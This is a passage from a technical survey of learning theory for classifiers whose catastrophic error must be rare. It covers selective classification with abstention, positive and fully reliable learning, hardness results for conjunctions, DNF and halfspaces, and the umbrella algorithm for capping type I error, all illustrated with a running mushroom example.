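Users can choose a point on this curve by setting a penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error, by capping risk and maximizing coverage, or by fixing coverage and minimizing risk. This resembles the choice between weights and caps. Chow showed in 1970 that if the distributions are known, the best rule under a relative penalty abstains whenever the probability of an error exceeds that penalty. In the running example with equally common classes and a relative penalty of 5%, the best rule accepts scores above 2.47, rejects those below −0.47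 and abstains in between. It predicts on 33% of cases and is wrong on 2.1% of those, whereas the best rule without abstention is wrong on 15.9% of all cases. It still accepts 0.7% of the dangerous cases.

### Matching the best hypothesis instead of the truth

Zero error generally can't be guaranteed in the agnostic setting, so El-Yaniv and Wiener set a weaker goal in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Wherever the classifier predicts, its error rate should be no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class, the one with the lowest true error rate overall. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) require every prediction to match the best hypothesis's prediction.

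Their low-error strategy first finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample. It then keeps every hypothesis whose sample error rate is at most 2σ higher, where

σ = 2√((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m),

and predicts only where all the kept hypotheses agree. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the best hypothesis is among them. Its sample error rate is at most σ above its true error rate, which is no higher than that of the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. That hypothesis's true error rate is in turn at most σ above its sample error rate. The two margins add up to 2σ.

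The next table applies the strategy to the running example with equal classes and δ = 0.05, assuming that sample error rates equal the true ones.

| Examples | Thresholds kept | Coverage | Dangerous cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.61 to 2.61 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.19 to 1.81 | 61% | 3.5% |
| 1 million | 0.55 to 1.45 | 78% | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 100% | 15.9% |

As the sample grows, the classifier accepts dangerous cases more often, because it approaches the best hypothesis, including its false positives. In the realizable setting, by contrast, all the predictions are correct, so extra data only adds coverage. Treating abstention as rejection doesn't change the last column.

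The problem is worse if dangerous cases are rare, because the hypothesis with the lowest overall error then accepts nearly everything. With a million examples, one in 1,000 of them dangerous, the strategy keeps the rules that accept nearly everything and all thresholds up to about 0.03. It accepts every case that scores above 0.03, including 49% of the dangerous ones, and abstains on almost all the others instead of rejecting them.

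### How quickly the low-error strategy stops abstaining

Wiener and El-Yaniv's coverage bound needs a Bernstein condition, which requires hypotheses with nearly the lowest error rate to make nearly the same predictions. If a hypothesis's error rate is r above the lowest, it may differ from the best hypothesis on at most B·r^β of cases, for some constants B ≥ 1 and 0 < β ≤ 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predictions then match the best hypothesis and

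coverage ≥ 1 − Bθ(4σ)^β.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, abstention shrinks as m^(−β/2). The most favorable value, β = 1, applies if one label is clearly more likely for every case and the best hypothesis always picks it. In the running example, β = 1/2, because the error rate rises with the square of the distance from the best threshold. Ten times as much data then reduces abstention by a factor of about 1.8, as in the table's drop from 39% to 22%.

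Gelbhart and El-Yaniv removed the condition by using a margin that is smaller when the lowest error rate is small. If that rate is R, their learner abstains on at most about 2θR of inputs, plus terms that vanish as the sample grows. For thresholds with R = 0.1%, 2θR is 0.4%. For the running example, with R = 15.9%, it is 64%, which is of little use.

They also show that some abstention can be permanent. Suppose every case is dangerous, and the class has only two hypotheses, which accept different groups that each make up a fraction R of the population. Both have an error rate of R, so they tie for best. A learner that must agree with every best hypothesis has to abstain on both groups forever. Here, abstaining prevents every false positive, but only because the two hypotheses accept different groups. If both accepted the same dangerous group, the learner would accept it too.

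For each case, the learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes among those that give the case the opposite label. It abstains if forcing that label raises the sample error rate by at most 2σ. Because minimizing mistakes is computationally hard, Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated this step with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear boundaries. They abstained first on the test cases with the smallest increase in error.

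They compared this ranking with the common practice of abstaining near the decision boundary, using six medical datasets and 100 training examples at a time. With linear rules, their ranking gave lower error rates on five of the six. On the Pima diabetes data, the common method's error never got below 8%, while their ranking's error fell steadily to zero as coverage fell. The theorem doesn't cover these results. With eight measurements and 100 examples, 2σ is more than 100%, so the formal strategy would abstain on everything.

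### Choosing the region and the classifier together

Huang and Juba (2025), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces*, object that the low-error strategy depends on a hard computation and that the region where it predicts need not have a low error rate. They look for the region and classifier that together give the lowest error rate within the region, which must contain a set share of the population.

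Their algorithm assumes normally distributed measurements and considers regions on one side of a plane through the center, which always contain half the population. For each classifier on a finite list, it marks the cases that the classifier gets wrong, then searches for a half containing few marked cases. It was the first polynomial-time method for agnostic selective classification with a guarantee relative to the best pair of classifier and half. If the best pair has an error rate of opt, the algorithm's is at most on the order of √opt, up to logarithmic factors. If opt is 1%, the bound is around 10%. For a related problem, *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) allows a wider family of distributions, but its bound is on the order of opt^(1/4), or around 32% for the same opt.

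Getting much closer to opt is probably infeasible. Huang and Juba show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a small additive error of opt if the plane need not pass through the center. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this result to planes through the center. When the permitted error is about 1/√n for n measurements, the running time must grow almost exponentially with n.

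If the only classifier on the list accepts everything, the marked cases are the dangerous ones, and the algorithm looks for the half of the population that contains the fewest of them. The error rate is the share of dangerous cases among those accepted. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, this share can't exceed 0.2% in any half. If the best half has a share of 0.01%, the bound is around 1%, which every half satisfies, including one that contains all the dangerous cases.

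## Reliable learning when no hypothesis fits the data

The low-error strategy matches the most accurate hypothesis in the class, so it repeats that hypothesis's false positives. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by using the best hypothesis with no false positives as the benchmark instead. Their model assumes nothing about how the labels arise, so cases that look identical to the classifier may sometimes be safe and sometimes dangerous. Any hypothesis that accepts such cases has false positives.

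In positive reliable learning, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a classifier whose joint false positive rate is at most ε and whose joint false negative rate is at most ε above the benchmark's.

### The benchmark and the most accurate rule

Suppose a population consists of 100 mushrooms with scores from 1 to 5. The class contains the threshold rules and the rule that rejects everything. In each row, the last three columns describe the rule that accepts that row's score and every higher score.

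| Score | Dangerous | Safe | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The most accurate rule accepts mushrooms that score 3 or higher. It makes 15 errors, including accepting 5 of the 40 dangerous mushrooms. The benchmark accepts only mushrooms that score 5. It accepts no dangerous mushrooms but rejects 40 of the 60 safe ones. This is as many errors as the rule that accepts everything makes, so a learner that counts all errors equally would not choose the benchmark.

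Which rules meet both conditions depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.1, even the most accurate rule qualifies, since it has 5% false positives and fewer false negatives than the benchmark. For the benchmark to be the only threshold rule that qualifies, ε must be below 0.01.

### Relabeling safe examples

Kalai and colleagues showed how to turn any ordinary agnostic learner into a reliable one by changing some of the labels. The reliable learner flips the label of each safe example to "dangerous" with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and leaves the dangerous examples alone. It then runs the agnostic learner on the new labels to find a hypothesis whose error rate on those labels is within ε²/2 of the lowest in the class.

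To see the effect, let FP and FN be a hypothesis's joint error rates under the original labels, and let π be the share of safe cases. Every original false positive is still an error under the new labels. The hypothesis also accepts a share π − FN of cases that are safe, and a fraction 1/2 − ε/4 of these now have the label "dangerous". Finally, it rejects a share FN of cases that are safe, and a fraction 1/2 + ε/4 of these have kept their label. Its new error rate is therefore

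FP + (1/2 − ε/4)(π − FN) + (1/2 + ε/4)FN = FP + (ε/2)FN + (1/2 − ε/4)π.

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so only FP + (ε/2)FN affects the choice. The labels of safe cases are now almost coin flips, so rejecting a safe case is only slightly worse than accepting it, while accepting a dangerous case still counts as a full error.

Both guarantees follow from comparing the learner's output h with the benchmark, which has no false positives and whose false negative rate we call opt. Since h has a new error rate at most ε²/2 above the benchmark's,

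FP(h) + (ε/2)FN(h) ≤ (ε/2)opt + ε²/2.

Dropping FP(h), which can't be negative, and dividing by ε/2 gives FN(h) ≤ opt + ε. Dropping FN(h) instead, and using the fact that opt is at most 1, gives FP(h) ≤ ε/2 + ε²/2 ≤ ε. The inequality also shows that h can have a false positive rate above ε²/2 only if it rejects fewer safe cases than the benchmark does.

With ε = 0.1, the learner in the mushroom example flips 47.5% of the safe labels. After this relabeling, the benchmark has an error rate of 30.5%, the lowest in the class. Accepting scores of 4 and above gives 30.8%, rejecting everything gives 31.5%, and the rule that was most accurate on the original labels gives 34%. The agnostic learner may exceed the lowest error rate by at most half a percentage point, so it must return a threshold of 4 or 5. The margin has to be this small because relabeling brings the error rates close together. The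 benchmark and the rule that rejects everything differ by 20 percentage points in false negatives, but their error rates after relabeling differ by only one point.

### Why a weight of 2/ε is enough

Minimizing FP + (ε/2)FN counts each false positive as much as 2/ε false negatives, or 200 when ε = 0.01. This keeps the joint false positive rate near zero. The rule that rejects everything has a weighted loss of at most ε/2, so a rule with a joint false positive rate above ε/2 can't have the lowest weighted loss.

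A learner can also apply the weight directly to its sample. Suppose it picks the hypothesis with the lowest value of FP + (ε/2)FN on the original examples, and all the observed rates are within ε/2 of the true ones. The benchmark has no false positives in the sample, so the chosen hypothesis has an observed false positive rate of at most ε/2 and no more observed false negatives than the benchmark. Allowing for sampling error, its true false positive rate is at most ε and its true false negative rate is at most opt + ε.

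### How much data each method needs

An even simpler method is to consider only the hypotheses with no observed false positives and choose the one with the fewest observed false negatives. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, analyze it for rules that accept a case if at least one condition on a list holds. The learner starts with every possible condition, such as "attribute 3 is present" or "attribute 3 is absent", and deletes each one that holds for at least one dangerous example. The remaining conditions form the most permissive rule in the class with no observed false positives. The learner uses only the dangerous examples, unlike the closure algorithm, which uses only the safe ones.

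With n attributes, on the order of n/ε² examples are enough. The proof requires only that every observed error rate be within ε/2 of the true one. The chosen rule has no observed false positives, so its true false positive rate is at most ε/2. The benchmark also has no observed false positives, so the chosen rule has no more observed false negatives than the benchmark, and its true false negative rate is at most opt + ε. The same argument works for any class of finite VC dimension d and requires on the order of d/ε² examples for a fixed δ.

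The relabeling method needs far more examples. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), agnostic learning to accuracy ε takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant factor. Replacing ε with ε²/2 gives 4(d + log(1/δ))/ε⁴ for the relabeling method.

We can use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, to calculate how many examples each method needs. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the direct method needs about 212,000 examples and the relabeling method about 8.5 billion.

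Agnostic learning can require far fewer examples if the best hypothesis is nearly perfect. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) proves that with m examples, a learner can come within a constant multiple of √(L(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m of the lowest error rate L. When L is close to zero, only the second term matters, and it shrinks much faster than the first as m grows. Relabeling removes this advantage because it raises every hypothesis's error rate to at least (1/2 − ε/4)π, or 28.5% in the mushroom example, even if some hypothesis originally made no errors.

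The relabeling method needs extra examples because of the coin flips, since a learner that applies the weight of 2/ε directly also works with d/ε² examples. But minimizing a weighted error, or finding the best rule without observed false positives, may take too much computing time. The relabeling method works with any agnostic learner and takes almost no longer than running that learner at the smaller accuracy parameter. It also leaves the distribution of cases unchanged, while adding copies of the dangerous examples would change it. This matters because many fast agnostic learners work only for particular distributions, such as the normal.

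The direct method also controls false positives much more tightly than its guarantee requires. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, 212,000 examples limit the false positive rate to about 0.005% with 95% probability, by the counting argument for finite classes. This is 200 times lower than the required 1%. Fewer than 1,000 examples would be enough to meet the 1% cap, and the rest are needed to compare false negative rates. A user can therefore set a strict limit on false positives and a looser margin for false negatives.

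### Learning from the dangerous examples alone

The benchmark rejects every dangerous case, so only safe examples can contradict it, by falling in the region it rejects. Kalai and Kanade therefore describe reliable learning as learning with one-sided noise, and they prove that it is equivalent to a form of learning in which deployment cases differ from training cases.

Diakonikolas and colleagues use this fact to reduce reliable learning to a problem without noise. They consider only the part of the population where the benchmark agrees with the label. There, the benchmark is the true rule, and the dangerous examples are a random sample of the cases it rejects. The learner doesn't need to know which safe examples belong to this part, because it discards all of them. It swaps the two classes and uses the methods for verified examples and imperfect unlabeled data to learn the rejected region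 from the dangerous examples and a reference distribution.

All the dangerous cases are in the restricted population, so if the learned rule errs on at most ε/2 of that population, its joint false positive rate is at most ε/2. The benchmark is already wrong on the safe cases outside that population, so the learner's false negative rate is at most opt + ε. The reduction requires the cases to follow a distribution close enough to the reference distribution, which in this work is normal.

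### Combining several rules

A forager may use a list of descriptions of edible mushrooms and accept any specimen that matches at least one. Kalai and colleagues show how to learn such lists using an agnostic learner for single descriptions. Suppose the benchmark is a list of s descriptions, none of which has false positives. The learner uses the relabeling method to find a description that accepts many cases but almost no dangerous ones. It then sets the accepted cases aside, looks for another such description for the rest, and repeats this s ln(2/ε) times.

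In each round, some description in the benchmark covers at least 1/s of the cases that the benchmark accepts but the learner does not yet accept. The learner can therefore find a description that does almost as well, which reduces the uncovered share to about 1 − 1/s of its previous size. False positives add up over the rounds, so each round gets only a small part of the total allowance. For s = 10 and ε = 0.01, there are 53 rounds, and each can be allowed to add less than 0.01% to the false positive rate.

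The learner gives a random label to every case it has set aside, so that it can search among the remaining cases without changing the distribution. Every hypothesis is wrong on half of the set-aside cases on average, so those cases don't affect which hypothesis has the lowest error rate.

### Answering "don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also define negative reliable learning, which reverses the roles of the two errors. The learner must make almost no false negatives, and it is compared with the hypothesis that has the fewest false positives among those with no false negatives. In the mushroom example, that hypothesis accepts scores of 2 and above.

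To achieve full reliability, the learner trains a positive reliable classifier and a negative reliable one, each with margin ε/4 and failure probability δ/2. It accepts a case if both accept it, rejects it if both reject it, and answers "don't know" if they differ. It therefore accepts a dangerous case only if the positive reliable classifier does, and rejects a safe case only if the negative reliable one does. Each kind of error occurs on at most ε/4 of cases, so the total error is at most ε/2.

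The benchmark for full reliability is the pair of classifiers that makes no errors when it answers and abstains least often. In the mushroom example, this pair accepts mushrooms that score 5, rejects those that score 1, and abstains on the 60 in between, which are the 40 safe mushrooms that the positive benchmark rejects and the 20 dangerous ones that the negative benchmark accepts. Whenever the two learned classifiers differ, one of them is wrong. Their combined error rate is at most ε above that of the two benchmarks, so the share of cases that the learner answers correctly is at most ε below the best possible.

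Unlike perfect selective classification, this method doesn't need a hypothesis that fits all the data. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the error rate is a share of all cases, including undecided ones. A classifier that decides few cases may therefore be wrong on a large share of those it decides.

### What a joint rate of ε permits

Unlike the closure algorithm, a positive reliable learner guarantees only that false positives will be rare. With ε = 0.01, a successful training run may produce a classifier that accepts 10,000 dangerous cases in every million.

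The limit on false positives, like any joint bound, has no effect if the share of dangerous cases is below ε. In the running example with one dangerous case in 1,000 and ε = 0.01, every threshold meets this limit. Every threshold also meets the condition on false negatives, because the benchmark is the rule that rejects everything. A learner that uses the weight of 200 would therefore meet both conditions, even though it would set the threshold at about 0.2 and accept 42% of the dangerous cases.

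Some of the algorithms are designed to use this. The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues first estimates the share of dangerous cases and accepts everything if the estimate is at most ε/2. Kalai and Kanade's reduction likewise returns a constant rule when either class is that rare.

*Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) defends joint rates by arguing that a learner can't make meaningful predictions about a class that is too rare. The argument is fair for random samples, which contain few examples of a rare class, but it doesn't apply to a learner that can collect dangerous examples separately.

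When one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a 5% cap on the type I error corresponds to a joint limit of 0.00005. If both margins shrink from 0.01 to that value, the direct method needs 40,000 times as many examples, and the relabeling method needs 1.6 billion times as many. With the direct method, lowering only the limit on false positives avoids most of this increase.

### When every useful hypothesis has false positives

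The benchmark may be the rule that rejects everything, in which case the learner can reject everything too. For example, if just one of the mushrooms with a score of 5 were dangerous, every threshold would produce false positives, and the benchmark would accept none of the 20 safe mushrooms it accepts now. The same would happen if such a mushroom made up only a billionth of the population, or if an expert had mislabeled a safe mushroom with that score as dangerous.

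More data can make a reliable learner less useful in this situation. In the running example, the direct method accepts a case only if it scores higher than every dangerous example. It typically rejects about 88% of safe cases with 1,000 dangerous examples, about 96% with 10,000, and 99.8% with a million. The direct method is approaching its benchmark, whereas the closure algorithm moved toward accepting everything on the same data.

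The relabeling method is less sensitive to this problem than the definition is. Its inequality still holds if we replace the benchmark with any other hypothesis c, provided that we include c's false positives:

FN(h) ≤ FN(c) + ε + (2/ε)FP(c).

With ε = 0.01, a hypothesis with a false positive rate of one in a million raises this bound by only 0.02 percentage points. The learner therefore can't reject everything if some hypothesis accepts many safe cases and almost no dangerous ones. In the running example with equal classes, a threshold of about 3.65 gives the lowest weighted error. It accepts 5% of safe cases and one in 7,600 dangerous cases, while the benchmark accepts nothing.

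In tolerant reliability, the user chooses a rate τ₊ of false positives and a rate τ₋ of false negatives to tolerate. The benchmark becomes the pair of hypotheses that gives the most correct answers within those rates. If a forager tolerates 1% false positives and 10% false negatives in the original mushroom example, the best pair accepts scores of 4 and 5, rejects scores of 1 and 2, and abstains on a score of 3. It answers 69 cases correctly, gets 11 wrong and abstains on 20, compared with 60 abstentions under full reliability.

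Kalai and colleagues give an algorithm for pairs of linear rules when the cases are uniformly distributed over a ball. It fits two polynomials, one for each rule, and limits their average size on the examples where a large value would mean an error. It then uses the polynomials' values as probabilities of accepting, rejecting or abstaining. Each error rate is at most ε above the rate the user tolerates, and the share of correct answers is at most ε below the benchmark's.

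These tolerances are still joint rates, and the margin ε can be larger than the tolerance. With τ₊ = 0.1% and ε = 1%, the classifier may have a false positive rate of 1.1%, eleven times the tolerance.

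## The computing time that one-sided guarantees take

A learner may have enough examples and still take far too long to find the rule that fits them best. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows at most polynomially with n, the number of attributes or measurements per case. The relabeling method turns any fast agnostic learner into a fast reliable one, so forbidding false positives makes coming within ε of the best rule at most slightly harder. For some classes, this restriction makes learning much easier.

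### Disjunctions and conjunctions

A disjunction accepts a case if at least one condition on a list holds, while a conjunction requires all of them. A learner can find a disjunction that rejects every dangerous example it has seen by deleting every condition that holds on any of them. Suppose mushrooms have four attributes, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the dangerous examples are 0100 and 0110. The example 0100 eliminates the conditions "1 absent", "2 present", "3 absent" and "4 absent", and 0110 also eliminates "3 present". The learner then accepts any mushroom that meets at least one of the three remaining conditions: "1 present", "2 absent" and "4 present". With 1,000 attributes and 100,000 dangerous examples, the algorithm takes about 100 million simple checks.

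The method also works for some DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas. A DNF formula is a disjunction of conjunctions, such as "accept if attributes 1 and 3 are present, or if attribute 2 is absent". Bshouty and Burroughs (2005), in *Maximizing Agreements with One-Sided Error with Applications to Heuristic Learning*, credit Valiant with showing that the method is fast if each conjunction is short. The learner treats every possible short conjunction as a single condition. With 100 attributes, there are 20,000 conjunctions of at most two conditions, but about 10¹⁵ of at most nine.

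Minimizing all mistakes is harder, even for plain disjunctions. Finding the disjunction with the fewest mistakes on a sample is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also lead to fast algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions* (2025) notes that several restricted kinds of algorithm need time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a multiple of √n, even when they can return a rule that isn't a disjunction. For broader kinds of algorithm, the known lower bounds are much weaker.

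For conjunctions, forbidding false positives doesn't help in the same way. If some conjunction fits all the data, the closure algorithm finds one quickly. Otherwise the learner has to choose which safe examples to reject. Suppose there are five attributes and five safe examples, each lacking a different attribute. Five dangerous examples lack attributes 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1. A conjunction that requires all five attributes rejects all ten examples. Dropping the requirement for attribute 1 lets in the safe example that lacks it, but the learner must then keep the requirements for 2 and 5, since dropping either would let in a dangerous example. It can drop at most two requirements, such as 1 and 3, and so accept at most two of the five safe examples.

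With many attributes, finding the conjunction that accepts the most safe examples and no dangerous ones is like inviting as many guests as possible to a party when certain pairs refuse to meet. Finding the longest guest list is NP-hard, and so is finding one close to it in length. Bshouty and Burroughs note that for conjunctions over n attributes, no fast algorithm can guarantee accepting even 1/n^0.99 as many safe examples as the best conjunction does, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

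Disjunctions are easier to learn than conjunctions because the learner can judge each condition of a disjunction separately. It must drop any condition that holds on a dangerous example, and keeping the others can only help. For a conjunction, a dangerous example shows that at least one of several requirements is necessary, but not which one. If false negatives were the catastrophic error, conjunctions would be easy and disjunctions hard.

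Bshouty and Burroughs conclude that for many classes, the one-sided problem is harder than minimizing all mistakes. They are comparing rough approximations, so this doesn't contradict the relabeling method. A learner that treats all mistakes alike can get at least half of the examples right by accepting everything or rejecting everything. If false positives are forbidden, it can only reject everything, which means it accepts no safe examples. The relabeling method needs an agnostic learner that comes within ε²/2 of the lowest error rate, so a rule that is right half the time isn't accurate enough.

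### Why a fast learner for conjunctions is unlikely

Bshouty and Burroughs also show that a fast one-sided learner for conjunctions would give a fast PAC learner for DNF, even if the rules it returned were not conjunctions. The DNF learner would run the one-sided learner in rounds, as in the earlier method for combining several rules. If the true rule is a DNF formula with ten conjunctions, and the one-sided learner always did at least as well as the best conjunction, the DNF learner would cover 1,000 safe examples in at most 66 rounds. The list of rules it found would fit the whole sample and, with enough examples, would also be accurate on new cases.

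Valiant asked in 1984 whether DNF formulas can be learned quickly. The best algorithm cited in *Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs* (Durgin and Juba, 2018) needs time and examples on the order of 2^(c·n^(1/3)) for some constant c. Durgin and Juba give separate evidence that conjunctions are hard to learn with one-sided error, which again applies to learners that may return any rule.

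The argument uses systems of constraints on true-or-false variables. A constraint might require at least one of the following: x₁ is true, x₄ is false or x₇ is true. To test whether a system has a solution, one labels its constraints dangerous and mixes in about as many random constraints labeled safe. If some assignment satisfies the whole system, then some conjunction accepts exactly the constraints that this assignment violates, which include none of the system's constraints and about one in eight of the random ones. But if the system is random, the two classes look the same, and about half of the constraints that any learned rule accepts will be dangerous.

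A fast learner would therefore distinguish solvable systems from random ones. Durgin and Juba assume that telling them apart is hard for at least one type of constraint in a broad family, even when the system has very many constraints. Under this assumption, one-sided learning is also hard for every class that can express conjunctions, including linear rules, unless the learner knows something about the distribution of cases.

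### DNF with queries

Kalai and colleagues showed that DNF can be learned without false positives in polynomial time if all combinations of attributes are equally likely and the learner can ask for the labels of cases it chooses. Since a DNF formula is a list of conjunctions, their method for combining rules can build the formula from an agnostic learner for single conjunctions. Kanade and Thaler call this the first indication that reliable learning may be easier than agnostic learning, because agnostically learning DNF under this uniform distribution was still a notorious open problem in 2014.

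The uniform distribution helps because long conjunctions rarely apply. Ten conditions all hold on fewer than one case in 1,000. If the benchmark has ten conjunctions and ε = 0.01, the learner can ignore any with ten or more conditions. It could learn the rest by elimination, without queries, but for 100 attributes it would have to start with about 10¹⁵ possible conjunctions.

### Polynomials that are accurate on one side

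Kanade and Thaler's own algorithms need neither queries nor assumptions about the distribution. They represent a rule f by a polynomial p in the attributes, with 1 standing for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The polynomial is a positive one-sided ε-approximation of f if

- p(x) ≥ 1 − ε wherever f accepts, and
- −1 − ε ≤ p(x) ≤ −1 + ε wherever f rejects.

The corresponding agnostic method needs p to be within ε of the correct value everywhere. Here p may be arbitrarily large where f accepts.

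The learner uses linear programming to find a polynomial p that minimizes the total loss on safe examples while staying at or below −1 + ε on every dangerous example. The loss on a safe example is 1 − p, or zero if p is at least 1. The learner then accepts a new case with probability (1 + p)/2, always accepting if p exceeds 1 and always rejecting if p is below −1.

The one-sided definition is enough because the benchmark never accepts a dangerous case. Large positive values of its polynomial p therefore occur only on safe cases, where they add nothing to the loss. The polynomial must still be accurate where the benchmark rejects, because some of those cases are safe. Each of these safe cases adds about 2 to the loss if p is near −1, but 1,001 if p is −1,000. A few losses that large could give the benchmark's polynomial a higher total loss than the polynomial of a rule with many more false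 negatives.

For a disjunction, the polynomial −1 + 2 × (number of conditions that hold) is a one-sided approximation. It equals −1 if no condition holds and is at least 1 otherwise. Its degree, the largest number of attributes multiplied together in a term, is 1. A two-sided approximation needs a degree on the order of √n, because it must stay near 1 whether one condition holds or all of them do.

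Kanade and Thaler's main example is the majority rule, which accepts a case if more than half of the attributes on a list are present. They use Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on an interval and grow very fast outside it. With 100 attributes, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 5 can stay between −1 and 1 for every count up to 50, then reach 2.17 at 51 and 3,363 at 100. Raising this polynomial to the fourth power, dividing by 4 and subtracting 1 gives values between −1 and −0.75 for counts up to 50, and above 4.5 from 51 on. The result is a one-sided approximation of degree 20 with ε = 1/4.

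For a fixed ε, the method learns majorities in time 2^Õ(√n), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. At the time, no known agnostic algorithm for arbitrary distributions had an exponent that grew more slowly than n. The same bound holds when false negatives are forbidden instead, so it also applies to fully reliable learning. But the method remains impractical for problems of even moderate size. A polynomial of degree 20 in 100 attributes can have more than 5 × 10²⁰ coefficients.

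The method also learns DNF formulas without false positives in time 2^Õ(√n). If it must avoid false negatives instead, it needs at least about 2^(n^(2/3)) time for some DNF formulas. For some linear rules with very large weights, even one-sided approximations need a degree proportional to n, so the method gives no speedup.

### Linear rules for normally distributed cases

Linear rules are easier to learn reliably when the n measurements follow a standard normal distribution. The relabeling method with a standard agnostic learner takes time n^O(1/ε²), where O hides constant factors, and there is strong evidence that agnostic learning can't be much faster. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis found a faster reliable learner in *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*.

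Let b be the share of cases on the smaller side of the benchmark's boundary. If b is larger than ε, the new learner takes time n^O(log(1/b)), multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on n. With ε = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the exponent of n falls from 10,000 to about 2.3. But the other factor can be very large. It is at most 2 to the power log(1/ε)^O(log(1/b)), so the method is slowest when the benchmark accepts very few cases or almost all of them.

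The learner uses the fact that every dangerous case lies on the side the benchmark rejects. Suppose the benchmark accepts 10% of cases and everything it rejects is dangerous. The dangerous cases then average −0.195 instead of 0 in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and 0 in every direction parallel to it, so the learner can use their average position to find which way the boundary faces. But if the rejected cases farthest from the boundary are safe, the average of the dangerous ones can be 0 in every direction. The learner then has to examine averages of squares or of products of several measurements.

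Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis prove that products of O(log(1/b)) measurements are enough to find some information about the boundary. They also show that safe labels can keep all products up to a length of that order from revealing the boundary. For ε below b/2, this gives a lower bound of n^Ω(log(1/b)) for statistical-query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages. Here Ω means "at least on the order of". Most known learning methods can work this way, but the bound doesn't rule out a faster algorithm of another kind.

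From these averages, the learner computes a small set of directions whose size doesn't depend on n. It picks a random combination of them and turns its boundary in that direction. If the new boundary still accepts dangerous examples, the learner repeats the calculation on cases in a thin strip parallel to that boundary. Each step has a constant chance of improving the boundary, but the learner can't check whether it did, because very different boundaries can have nearly the same error rate. It therefore repeats the whole process many times. For example, if a run needs ten successful steps and each succeeds with probability 1/3, about one run in 59,000 will work.

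### Several linear rules

The November 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which learns from verified examples and unlabeled data, takes time n^O(log(k/ε)) for k linear rules. Their reduction turns it into a reliable learner for rules that accept a case if any of k linear rules accepts it. By comparison, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives n^Õ(k²/ε²) as the best running time for agnostically learning arbitrary functions of k linear rules. With k = 3 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the exponent is about 5.7 for the reliable learner and 90,000 for the agnostic one. For a single linear rule that splits the cases fairly evenly, the 2024 algorithm has the better bound.

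The new algorithm looks for a direction in which the dangerous examples don't match a normal distribution. It cuts the space into thin strips across that direction, then repeats the search within each strip. Once the averages match those of a normal distribution in all remaining directions, the benchmark can accept only a small share of the strip, because a large region without dangerous examples would change the averages. The learner rejects these strips if they contain enough dangerous examples, and accepts everything else.

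These gains depend on a benchmark with no false positives. If even the best rule accepts some dangerous cases, the dangerous cases no longer all lie on one side of its boundary. The hardness result in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, mentioned earlier, then applies, even if the share of safe cases among those a polynomial-time learner accepts may be about 1/√(log n) below the best share. Disjunctions also become harder to learn, because the elimination method deletes conditions that the best disjunction uses when that disjunction accepts a dangerous example. One fast algorithm that Durgin and Juba cite for this situation guarantees only a result within a factor of about √n of the best disjunction.

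## Setting a threshold that caps the catastrophic error rate

The algorithms above are slow because they search a whole class for its best rule. A learner can avoid this search by training any model that scores each case, then choosing only the threshold above which the classifier accepts a case. This method caps the type I error whichever model is used, but it does not guarantee anything about the tolerable error.

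### The umbrella algorithm

The umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues works with any classifier that produces a score, such as logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network. It has five steps:

1. Split the labeled dangerous cases at random into two halves.
2. Train the model on the first half and all the safe cases.
3. Score the n dangerous cases in the second half, the calibration sample, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
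4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, where v(k) is the probability of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α.
5. Accept a new case only if it scores above the k-th smallest calibration score.

Written out, v(k) is the sum of C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n.

To see why this works, let q be the score that exactly a fraction α of all dangerous cases exceed. The classifier's catastrophic error rate exceeds the cap only if its threshold is below q. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens only if at least k calibration cases score below q. Each calibration case scores below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the probability of exceeding the cap is v(k).

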